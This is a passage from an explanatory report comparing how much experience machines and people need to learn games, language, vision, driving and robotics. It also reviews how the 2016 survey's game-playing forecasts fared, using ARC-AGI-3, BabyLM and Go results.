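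In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured learning separately for each game mechanic. They identified 69 recurring mechanics, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it, in 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Their world model, WARC, is a small network that first trains on recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. It is then run on a recording of a new game, where it predicts each next screen and adjusts its weights after every step. An exposure is one earlier occurrence of a mechanic. They count a mechanic as learned once WARC predicts at least 80% of the affected cells correctly and stays at that level for the rest of the recording.

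WARC learned half of the mechanics within about 80 exposures and four fifths in total. Without weight updates, it learned only one in seven. Its accuracy over all exposures was 69% when it was first trained on other games, compared with 35% when it started from random weights. Some of what it learned was general. For example, after seeing one move upwards, it could predict the first move to the left. But the first time a wall blocked an object, it predicted that the object would pass through.

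Onoda and colleagues didn't test people on the same measure, but a rough comparison is possible. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a game whose first level takes fewer than five actions and whose sixth takes about 50. People can therefore complete a level in fewer actions than WARC typically needs as examples of a single mechanic. However, the criterion is strict, and 21 of the 69 mechanics are counters, such as a bar that shrinks with each move, which a person could ignore.

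Knowing the mechanics was also far from enough to win. Guidance from WARC raised a simple exploring program's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 0.15% to 0.46%. With a perfect model of what each action would do, the same program scored only 1.4%. The program looked for new situations without any information about the goal, so most of the difficulty must lie in working out the goal and planning how to reach it.

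### How human-like is this learning?

A model can match the number of actions that people need without learning as they do, because it may have seen something similar in training. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, two earlier sets of puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 used the right numbers for the colours, although its instructions didn't mention them. A developer can also generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 prevent a model from memorising particular levels but protect less well against practice on games of the same general type. ARC Prize's results can't rule out such practice for Astra.

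Some evidence suggests that narrow preparation didn't transfer far to other games, at least in early 2026. A harness developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but left it at 0% on a third. Learn2Play Bench protects against prior knowledge better than most tests, because its rules differ from what ordinary knowledge would suggest. Reason to Play offers less protection, because hiding the names of objects doesn't disguise how a game like Zelda works, which many websites describe.

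The number of actions also leaves out the thinking behind them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the cost covers the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. In a separate test where Astra could write and run code, it built models of the games and searched them for good moves. Astra could use these models to try out a plan many times without using an action, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. The human testers had no code interpreter and no scratch pad. Counting actions is still valid, since real experience is often the scarce resource, but Astra may need few actions partly because it can compute so much between them.

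Brain recordings offer a more direct test of similarity. Botos and colleagues found that the language models' internal states predicted players' brain activity about ten times better than the reinforcement learning agents' did. The match depended on how the models represented the current state of the game, not on their planning or reasoning. It is therefore evidence that people and models represent a game in related ways, but it provides little evidence about whether they learn from it in the same way.

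### A saving without a win

A low action count shows efficient learning only if the learner can use what it learned. Arjmandi (2026) claims in *Sensi* that an agent for ARC-AGI-3 is 50 to 94 times more sample-efficient than comparable systems. The agent made separate calls to a language model to describe what had changed on the screen, keep a list of conclusions, choose the next action, and judge how well it understood each topic. When its understanding was rated at least 8 out of 10, the agent treated its conclusions as established facts and moved on to the next topic.

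The second version of Sensi finished its whole list of topics in about 32 actions, while other systems reportedly needed 1,600 to 3,000 to form a working model of a game. The claimed saving is therefore roughly 50- to 94-fold. But the second version solved no levels, while the first, which had neither the topics nor the judge, solved two. In the second version, the step that compared screens made mistakes, and the agent built a consistent but false account of the game from them. The judge received only the agent's conclusions, so it could reward consistency but could not check whether the conclusions were true.

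Arjmandi reports the failure openly and argues that the learning method works and only the perception needs fixing. The result doesn't support that, because a sample count is only meaningful if the agent reached a stated standard of play, and this one never did. The 32 actions measure how quickly it judged its own answers good enough. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this mistake by scoring an unsolved level as zero.

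### First success and expert play

Even a genuine first win is far from expertise. Working out how an ARC-AGI-3 game operates is more like a first lesson in Go than a professional career. The levels have fixed rules and no opponent who improves, people usually finish a game in minutes, and the score gives no extra credit for efficiency beyond 15% above the human baseline.

However, AlphaGo Zero compared worst with people at the beginner's stage, where it needed roughly 20,000 times as many games. Pretrained models now seem to have closed most of that gap, at least in small, turn-based games with fixed rules. None of these studies followed a model from its first game to mastery of a game as deep as Go, so they don't show how many games it would need to get from beginner to expert.

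## Sample efficiency outside games

Outside games, the estimated ratio of machine to human practice ranges from below one to more than 100,000. The hundredfold gap between AlphaGo Zero and Lee Sedol is therefore a poor guide to how much practice machines need in general. Much of the variation comes from different standards for what counts as the same level of skill.

### Language

Estimates of how many words a child hears vary about tenfold. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects three estimates for the first five years, the widest ranging from 6 to 60 million words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses transcripts of 42 children and gets about 1,537 words an hour of speech addressed to the child. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 34 million words by age five. If that title is right, children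 learn more from each word as they get older, so the sample-efficiency ratio between children and language models depends on the child's age.

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, put the total for American children at under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. That is at least 150,000 times as much if each token counts as a word, or about 110,000 times if a token averages three quarters of a word. Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models would raise the ratio to between a few hundred thousand and a few million.

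These ratios compare the amounts of text that models and people learn from, without matching them for skill. Llama 3's training text covered dozens of languages, 17% of it was computer code, and no teenager knows most of what it contains.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers' report on the first challenge, bases the larger limit on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child would hear 84 million words in twelve years, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million.

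Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition, usually to ten passes through the text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that children don't hear everything hundreds of times and that long training favours well-funded groups. The 2026 challenge added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. It also lets a larger model write text for the small one or give it feedback, as a parent might, but this text counts towards the limit on training text.

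The most widely used test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is", and measures how often a model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual adults score close to 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It also cites evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words.

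On this test, the model needs more than twice as much text as a child, or more than 20 times as much if ten passes through the text count as ten times the experience. Both ratios are lower bounds, because the model still falls short of the adult score, but they are far smaller than 150,000. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so learning this kind of grammar seems to take only a small fraction of the text used to train a large model.

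The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. A version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, was trained on 10 million words and scored 65% on a benchmark of constructions used in arguments for innate grammar. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training it on 50 million words did not help. A learning curve that flat gives no way to estimate how much text the model would need.

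The small models also lack the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which mattered a great deal for unfamiliar games. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test entrants for this ability, but found that 100 million words was too little for it to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A language model that learns a new game in a few dozen moves has therefore probably read at least 25 times as much as a child hears before adolescence.

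### What has worked with limited text

GPT-BERT, the model with the BLiMP scores of 81% and 86%, won the 2024 challenge. It trains on two tasks, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. The organisers used it as a baseline in 2025, and no entry in the 100-million-word track beat it. The winner on language tasks, which learned to restore text with many words hidden, averaged 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, the winner trained most on words it predicted poorly and scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline.

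Many entrants have tried to make training more like childhood, with less success. Putting simple sentences before complex ones hasn't helped consistently, and Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children either. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on both images and text has beaten the baselines, although the organisers' image data may be part of the reason. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children learn in different ways. That seems right, because a model that learned as children do should benefit from text that resembles what they hear.

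Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten leading models in the 10-million-word track of 2026, as of 8 September. An automated research system developed their model, which ranked first with an overall score of 42.25. All ten models scored within 1.6 points of each other. Their BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%, lower than GPT-BERT's 81%, but the 2024 rules did not limit repetition and the scoring may differ. On a test of tracking objects through a series of moves, the ten scored between 17% and 29%, while guessing gives 20%.

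More training text has not solved that problem. The best model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) learns how to split words into pieces. After training on 100 million words, it scored 78% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for the same design with fixed pieces, but it scored only 22% on tracking objects.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the amount of training text but not the compute. They point out that training compute grows about fourfold a year while the amount of web text grows by only 3%, so developers may run short of text before compute. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens.

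Standard methods soon stop working under these conditions. After too many passes a model fits its training text too closely and predicts new text less well, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues largely fixed this with weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength. The prediction error L then fell steadily as the number of parameters N, in billions, increased:

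L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43.

A 300-million-parameter model has an error of about 3.60, and no model trained this way can get below 3.43, however large. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models brought the error below that limit. A likely reason is that each model picks up different patterns in the same text.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of these techniques. This estimate compares extrapolations to unlimited computing, so it has not been shown directly with trained models. In a separate test, they took models that already had general training and trained them further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The result beat a standard run on 73 billion tokens, a saving they put at 17.5-fold. Either saving is valuable to a developer, but a fivefold saving would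 only lower a ratio from 150,000 to 30,000.

### Vision through a child's eyes

Cameras worn by children give researchers a sample of what a child sees. For the SAYCam recordings, three children wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) puts the total at 472 hours. A newer collection, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children.

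*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes CVCL, a 2024 model trained on 61 hours of recordings from one child. The model learned to give matching representations to video frames and words that occurred together, and different ones to those that did not. This taught it which objects some words refer to, and according to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), it could also recognise new examples of those objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), by Vong and Lake, extended the work to all three children, with seven times as much data.

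A child is awake for about 9,500 hours between 6 and 32 months, at 12 hours a day, so CVCL had about 0.6% of that experience, and it learned far less than a child does. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) tested a SAYCam-trained model on scenes from Ego4D, which 923 people filmed at 74 sites, and the model did very poorly. The SAYCam children lived in only four homes, and the model relied on familiar surroundings to recognise things. A toddler also spends most of the time in one or two homes, but can recognise a hand in an unfamiliar kitchen.

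More video may not be enough to teach a model intuitive physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tentatively reaches this conclusion and describes a test that shows a model possible and impossible events, then checks whether the impossible ones depart further from its predictions. Children also push, drop and chew things, and video records only what this looks like.

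The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objects that these models learn too differently from children to tell us anything about children. The objection is serious for theories of child development but matters less for counting samples, because CVCL shows that 61 hours of ordinary home life contain enough information to learn what some words mean.

### Driving

In an essay in DeepLearning.AI's *Interviews & Essays*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun asks how people learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours. By his figures, programs that imitate people need hundreds of thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning needs millions. Those are at least 10,000 and 100,000 times as many hours as a person needs. The figures are round numbers, and "fairly safely" is not a measured standard.

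A 16-year-old has also been awake for about 93,000 hours, at 16 hours a day, and has spent them learning to see, judge speed and guess what other people will do. If all those hours count as preparation, 200,000 hours of imitation is only about twice as much. As in the Atari comparison, counting every waking hour overstates the machine's sample efficiency, but the choice of what to count changes the ratio by a factor of several thousand.

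Carmakers can collect far more driving data from their customers. A billion miles at 30 miles an hour is about 33 million hours, or more than a million times a teenager's 20 hours. Most of it is a record of other people driving. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that watching a difficult skill is very different from practising it. It also points out that nervous Tesla owners are likely to switch off the self-driving software before a construction site or a crash, so the company can't see how the software would have performed.

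Systems that practise in simulation need much less human driving. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) describes one that used 30 minutes of human driving and trained in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics processor. It reportedly coordinates well with human drivers. The 30 minutes is less than a teenager's 20 hours, but it excludes the simulated driving, where the system got most of its practice.

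A narrow task can also make a machine seem to learn much faster than a person. NVIDIA's *Teaching a self-driving car to follow a lane in under 20 minutes* reports an early experiment with a real car on a private road. The car earned reward for its speed until the safety driver took over. The developers had already found good training settings in a simulator, and following an empty lane is only a small part of driving.

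### Robots

According to *Mulligan* (2026), the robot grasping system QT-Opt needed months of robot time across a fleet. Two later methods, SERL and CQN, train in minutes on a single robot. They need less time partly because their task is easier, since the robot starts each attempt from a narrow range of positions.

*E2HiL* (2026) explains that physical practice takes so much time and human work because rewards are rare and people often have to step in. Letting a robot set up its own next attempt saves human work but often makes training much longer. In many leading systems, a person therefore takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the robot learns from the corrections. A count of the robot's practice doesn't include the years that person spent learning to handle objects.

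*RL-100* (2025) reports 100% success on eight real tasks and seven hours of operation in a shopping mall without retraining. It also claims "human-level efficiency", which seems to refer to how well the trained robot works rather than how much practice it needed.

Learning in simulation also takes less practice than it used to, continuing a trend that Dorner measured up to 2020. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) cut training on a simulated surgical grasping task from 1.1 million steps to 420,000, and from 1,000 demonstrations to 10. It used symmetry to get more from each example, much as AlphaGo Zero did by rotating boards.

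Human figures to compare with these are hard to find, because an adult can do many such tasks at the first attempt. An infant may be a fairer comparison for a robot that starts from nothing. Babies take most of their first year, or at most about 4,400 waking hours, to become good at picking up small objects. QT-Opt's months of robot time could be of a similar order.

### What makes games favourable

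A program learning Go has a perfect simulator, a clear score, quick feedback and unlimited repetition. Removing each of these affects the number of samples it needs in a different way.

Without a perfect simulator, a system has to wait for rare events. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a system needs ten examples of it. A good simulator can produce all ten at once, while real driving would take about a million hours. An imperfect simulator helps only with the situations it covers. MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* describes a simulated car that learned to make 90-degree turns into oncoming traffic because its data didn't include such situations. Losing the simulator matters much less in Atari, because an agent can see most of what many of the games contain in two hours of play.

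When a task has no clear score, people have to show the system what good performance looks like. The self-play driving system had a simple reward for reaching its goal safely, and it used 2,500 times less human driving than comparable approaches. Without that reward, its designers would probably have had to rely on imitation, which by this comparison takes about 1,250 hours of human driving. But the reward alone was not enough, because self-play without human examples can produce driving that is effective but too strange for people to share a road with.

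Slower feedback makes it harder to tell which decision was responsible for a result. In the worst-case bound for one player, doubling the number of decisions in a game multiplies the number of games needed by eight, or by four if the only reward comes at the end. Hilton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits suggested a milder effect on the computing needed, mostly a constant factor. Language is easier than Go in this respect because a language model gets feedback on its prediction after every token, while AlphaGo Zero got one result for about every 178 moves.

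Limits on repetition make many methods impractical, though they don't change how many samples a method needs. AlphaGo Zero made about 870 million moves in three days. A robot making one move a second without stopping would need almost 28 years to make that many. *WorldSample* (2026) calls the cost of physical trial and error the fundamental bottleneck in training robots this way. Text has a different limit, because a model learns less from rereading a page than from playing a new game of Go. Kim and colleagues' models eventually got worse when trained repeatedly on the same text.

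### Whether one ratio can describe a learner

The table gives the machine's experience divided by the person's. Asterisks mark estimates that assume 12 waking hours a day.

| Skill | Human experience | Machine experience | Level compared | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | Under 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens | No common level | Over 150,000 | Wilcox and colleagues, 2025 |
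| Basic grammar | About 50 million words | 100 million words | Adult BLiMP score, which the model just misses | Over 2, or over 20 with ten passes | Bazin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Linking words to objects | 9,500 hours* | 61 hours of video | Some words; the child learns far more | 0.006 | *EgoBabyVLM*, 2026 |
| Driving, by imitation | 20 hours | Hundreds of thousands of hours | "Fairly safe" driving | Over 10,000 | LeCun, *Interviews & Essays*, undated |
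| Driving, by reinforcement learning | 20 hours | Millions of hours | "Fairly safe" driving | Over 100,000 | LeCun, *Interviews & Essays*, undated |
| Driving, by self-play | 20 hours | 30 minutes of human driving, plus simulation | Not matched | 0.025, without the simulation | *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies*, 2026 |
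| Grasping | Up to 4,400 hours* | Months of robot time | Picking up objects, loosely matched | Unclear, perhaps near 1 | *Mulligan*, 2026 |
| Surgical grasping, simulated | Not measured | 420,000 steps | Success in the simulator | None | *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, 2025 |

No single ratio can describe a learner across these domains, and an average would not help predict how it will do on a new task. Networks trained to predict text have a ratio above 150,000 for general language and perhaps as low as 2 for basic grammar. In the unfamiliar grid games of Reason to Play, the best of these networks won its first levels in about as many steps as people did.

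There could still be one underlying difference in learning ability. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* believes the brain is much more sample-efficient than current networks, though they agree the comparison is hard to make precise. They may well be right, but every ratio in the table also reflects differences in prior knowledge or in the level reached, and none of these studies held both fixed.

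The breadth of a task may be a better guide than its domain to how much experience a machine needs. Machines come closest to human amounts of experience on narrow tasks, such as judging a fixed list of grammatical contrasts, driving in an empty lane or controlling a robot that always starts from nearly the same position. The ratio of machine to human experience is largest for systems that have to handle whatever readers give them or whatever they meet on the road. Developers estimating how much practice a new task will take should probably start with how much the situations will vary.

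## Dated forecasts that turned on sample efficiency

In 2016, machine learning researchers forecast when AI would succeed at three game-playing tasks with strictly limited practice: about 2023 for half of Atari games, 2028 for an unfamiliar computer game and 2034 for Go. The best-known systems have not clearly met any of the three. An Atari milestone with no limit on practice was reached about five years earlier than forecast.

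### The 2016 survey

For the survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each respondent saw only a few of the 32 milestones, so each forecast is based on a few dozen answers. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

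| Task | Practice allowed | Answers | Published forecast | Median direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players | As many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 years (2034) | 8.5 years (about 2025) |
| Beat novices on half of Atari games | 20 minutes | 33 | 6.6 years (2023) | 5 years (2021) |
| Play a random computer game like a novice | Under 10 minutes | 44 | 12.4 years (2028) | 10 years (2026) |
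| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | No limit | 38 | 8.8 years (2025) | 10 years (2026) |

The direct answers come from Levermore (2023), who checked how the survey's forecasts had done. Each is the median number of years respondents gave when asked how long it would be until a task had an even chance of being feasible. For Go, the direct answer is nine years earlier than the published forecast.

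### How the answers became dates

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked others how likely the task was to be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but asking about fixed periods tends to produce later dates. For example, respondents asked for years gave a 50% chance that AI could write a top-40 song within 10 years, while those asked for probabilities gave 27.5%. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that fixed periods produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three.

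Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers. They averaged everybody's probabilities for each future year and took the year when the average reached 50% as the forecast. People who think a task is very far off keep this average low for many years. Their effect on the average and the fixed-period answers probably explain most of the nine-year difference for Go.

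*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tested these choices on a later edition of the survey. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast, but taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean changed it a lot. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

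### Why one Atari forecast has two dates

According to the published figures, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a program to beat professional testers on all Atari games by about 2025. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* and got late 2033.

They used a different way of combining the curves. A gamma curve is defined by a shape and a scale, and multiplying the two gives the average wait. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale separately, then built a single curve from them. Suppose three people's curves have these values:

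| Person | Shape | Scale | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| B | 10 | 1 year | 10 years |
| C | 4 | 4 years | 16 years |

The median shape is 4 and the median scale is 4 years, so the combined curve is the same as C's and reaches 50% after 14.7 years. Averaging the three people's probabilities instead gives 10.4 years. The real answers may have produced a gap in the same way. Other milestones also moved later under this method. Winning at poker moved from about 2020 to mid-2021, and writing a bestseller moved from 2049 to 2059.

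Zhang and colleagues chose the method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers, but in this case it did worse. They report that DeepMind's Agent57 met the milestone in March 2020, five years before one date and more than 13 before the other. They had also run a new survey in late 2019, and its respondents still expected the milestone in 2024.

Levermore, however, lists the same milestone as unmet in February 2023. He may have read "all Atari games" literally, since Agent57 beat the human reference on the 57 standard games and the console has hundreds more. Zhang and colleagues' view seems more sensible, because the survey described DQN as beating testers on 47% of games, a result on the standard set, which gave respondents good reason to think of that set.

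Agent57 reached the required scores sooner than researchers expected, but it needed tens of years of play to do so, so its success is not evidence that they were too pessimistic about sample efficiency.

### The same tasks in later surveys

AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, repeated it in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. Both editions kept the three tasks with limited practice, with only minor changes in wording. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues omitted all three.

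In 2023, each task received about 250 estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and the three tasks are not among those six. Respondents in 2023 therefore expected even the Go task by about 2033, slightly earlier than the 2034 forecast from 2016. Across the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

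The original forecast put the 20-minute Atari task in early 2023, but respondents in late 2023 still gave it a future date. This is only weak evidence that the task remained unsolved, because they were estimating from general knowledge of the field and may not have known the latest result on every task. One forum commenter on the 2022 data complained that researchers had put several milestones about five years away, including at least one that a system had already reached.

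AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of the survey and summarizes the answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle refers to advanced AI in general, and forecasts for individual tasks don't necessarily change in the same way. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when respondents expected human-level AI and when they expected particular milestones.

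### Atari in 20 minutes

In February 2023, Levermore judged that none of the three practice-limited tasks had been met. Only the Atari result counts against the forecasters, whose median direct answers had given that task an even chance of being met by then and the Go and random-game tasks only about a 10% chance each.

Levermore scored the forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if it was not. The average of these squares is called a Brier score, and lower is better. By this method, the Atari task scores 0.25 and the other two score 0.01 each. The average over all 32 milestones was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Levermore concluded that, compared with the experts' predictions, AI had progressed more slowly in game playing and faster in writing text and code.

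EfficientZero had already appeared by the time of this judgement, and one forum commenter argued that it might have met the Atari milestone. Its average score rose roughly in a straight line to about 1.9 times the professional tester's after two hours of play, so after twenty minutes it should have been about 0.3 times the tester's. The commenter thought a novice might do no better.

This argument has several problems. The milestone depends on how many games the program wins, so EfficientZero's median of 109% is a better guide than its mean. Twenty minutes is about 18% of the test's 1.85 hours, so if scores rose linearly with playing time, the median would be about 20% of the tester's score. Scores in individual games may not rise linearly, because an agent that improves only after finding its first reward by chance could still be playing almost at random after 20 minutes.

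The choice of games is a bigger obstacle. EfficientZero played only the 26 easier games of the two-hour test. Half of the 57 standard games, rounded up, is 29, so beating novices on all 26 would still not be enough. BBF's later results on 55 games would be a better starting point, but they also come from two hours of play.

The survey also never defined a novice's score. A first-time player would presumably score much lower than the professional tester, so in some games 20% of the tester's score might be enough to beat a novice. To settle the question, researchers would have to record scores from people new to each game and stop the program's training at 20 minutes.

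The task is therefore unresolved. The survey's definition of "feasible" requires only that a well-funded laboratory be able to do it. One may already be able to, but scores after two hours can't show that.

### A new game in ten minutes

The random-game task allows a system to train on other games first, so it suits pretrained models. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant because people who finished those games typically took about eight minutes, close to the survey's limit.

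The survey question was about "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", which could be a flight simulator, a three-dimensional shooter or a strategy game that takes hours to finish. ARC-AGI-3 contains only small turn-based games, so a model can take any amount of time between moves without using game time. In a real-time game, it would have to choose its moves while the game continued.

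Well-known games are also a poor test, because a pretrained model may have read guides to them. A fair trial would pick recent or unpublished games at random from many genres and give novices and the model the same ten minutes. Models have arguably met the milestone for small turn-based games, but not for computer games in general. The forecast of 2028 still looks reasonable.

### Go on a champion's number of games

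For the Go task, Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee Sedol had played an estimated 50,000 games. KataGo used eight times that many to play like a strong club player and 50 times that many to reach strong professional level. Neither KataGo nor AlphaGo Zero met the milestone, and there is little sign that their developers tried to. Self-play games are easy to generate, so a developer who wants a stronger program has little reason to stop at 50,000.

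The question requires a program to train "only on as many games" as the best players have played. It doesn't specify what this limit covers, which could determine whether a future program qualifies.

Human game records seem to be allowed, as long as they count towards the total. The original AlphaGo would have failed on these records alone, because it learned from 160,000 expert games before it began to play against itself.

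Search is also allowed, since the question doesn't limit computing. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in 4.9 million games. The same computing spread over 50,000 games of the same length would allow about 157,000 simulations per move. The network would get much better moves to imitate but only 50,000 game results from which to learn to judge who is winning. AlphaGo Zero's run doesn't show whether that would be enough.

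The Go question is least clear about pretraining. The random-game question allows training on other games, and the 20-minute Atari question rules out game-specific knowledge, but the Go question does neither. It would be reasonable to allow general knowledge but count any Go games in the pretraining data toward the limit. A language model trained on 100,000 game records would then exceed the limit before playing any games.

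### A trend forecast for Go

Another way to date the Go milestone is to assume that sample efficiency in Go improves as fast as Dorner found it had in Atari, where it doubled every 10 to 18 months. If a program needs r times as many games as a champion and efficiency doubles every m months, the gap closes after

m · log₂(r) months.

A 98-fold gap takes 6.6 doublings, or between 66 and 119 months. The table counts from October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero.

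| Comparison | Gap | Doublings | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's games before it overtook AlphaGo Lee, against 50,000 | 49-fold | 5.6 | 2022 to 2026 |
| Its whole three-day run, against 50,000 | 98-fold | 6.6 | 2023 to 2027 |
| Its whole three-day run, against 20,000 | 245-fold | 7.9 | 2024 to 2029 |
| Its 40-day run, against 50,000 | 580-fold | 9.2 | 2025 to 2031 |

The uncertainty about Lee's lifetime total has little effect on the forecast. Lowering the total from 50,000 to 20,000 delays the forecast by one to two years, while varying the doubling time produces a spread of four to six years within each row.

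All of these dates are earlier than the survey's published forecast of 2034, but they depend on the doubtful assumption that the Atari trend applies to Go. Atari researchers competed for years to get better scores from a small, fixed amount of play. Go had no comparable contest, and KataGo's public run went on to produce more than 90 million games. The early dates in the table have passed without a known success, perhaps because the trend doesn't apply to Go or because developers had other aims.

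The known results for Go also look uneven, with one large drop in the number of games needed and then almost no change, so there is no steady trend to extrapolate. The AlphaGo that beat Lee had played roughly 2,000 times as many games as he had. AlphaGo Zero cut that to 98 times within 19 months of the match, a drop that would have taken about 44 months at even the fastest Atari rate. The first ratio is rough, so the drop may be overstated. KataGo then reached strong professional level in 2019 with about as many games as AlphaGo Zero had played when it overtook AlphaGo Lee.

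### Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. As the question is usually described, the system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play and pass several tests unrelated to games.

The Metaculus limit of 100 hours is about 54 times as long as the Atari test, which lasts just under two hours, and a ninth of DQN's training time. But Montezuma's Revenge is much harder than most Atari games to learn by trial and error, because rewards are rare. DeepMind's MEME, which mastered all 57 standard games, played each for roughly 15 to 20 times the Metaculus limit.

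A single system has to meet all the conditions, so the date forecasters give depends on the condition they expect to take longest. The date is not a forecast for the Atari condition alone.

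## What the comparisons imply for the progress of general learners

Some writers think the gap in experience between people and machines suggests that general learners, systems that can learn many different tasks without being redesigned for each, are a long way off, while others think it suggests they could arrive suddenly. There are five main arguments of this kind. The results of 2026 have most weakened the claim that machines always need far more experience than people to learn something new. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that slow feedback limits what machines can learn from real work.

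### Machines learn slowly, so general competence is distant

1. Machines need far more experience than people to learn a new task.
2. A generally competent system has to learn new tasks about as quickly as people do.
3. Researchers won't close the gap soon.

If all three are true, general competence is a long way off. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later SSI, believes the first. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks this kind of over-preparation helps explain why a model can pass hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and later bring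 back the first.

Patel adds that people are easier to teach. A junior researcher learns by reading a colleague's code and hearing how the colleague thinks, while a model usually needs tasks whose answers a program can check. He made a similar argument in 2026, writing that a model needs the work of many experts to master each new skill.

Neither concludes that general competence is far away, and Sutskever thinks the problem can be solved. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, comes closer to the full argument. She thought a single model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person before it could transform the economy. She also doubted researchers could design a learning rule that efficient by hand, because the standard way of adjusting a network's weights had not become dramatically more sample-efficient in decades. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent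 of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that depends on language.

But Cotra also described how slow training can get around this obstacle by producing a network that learns quickly through a process of its own, which researchers call meta-learning. In 2020 she knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning this way something that would take a person several minutes to learn, such as an unfamiliar video game. The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 are such a demonstration, at least for small turn-based games.

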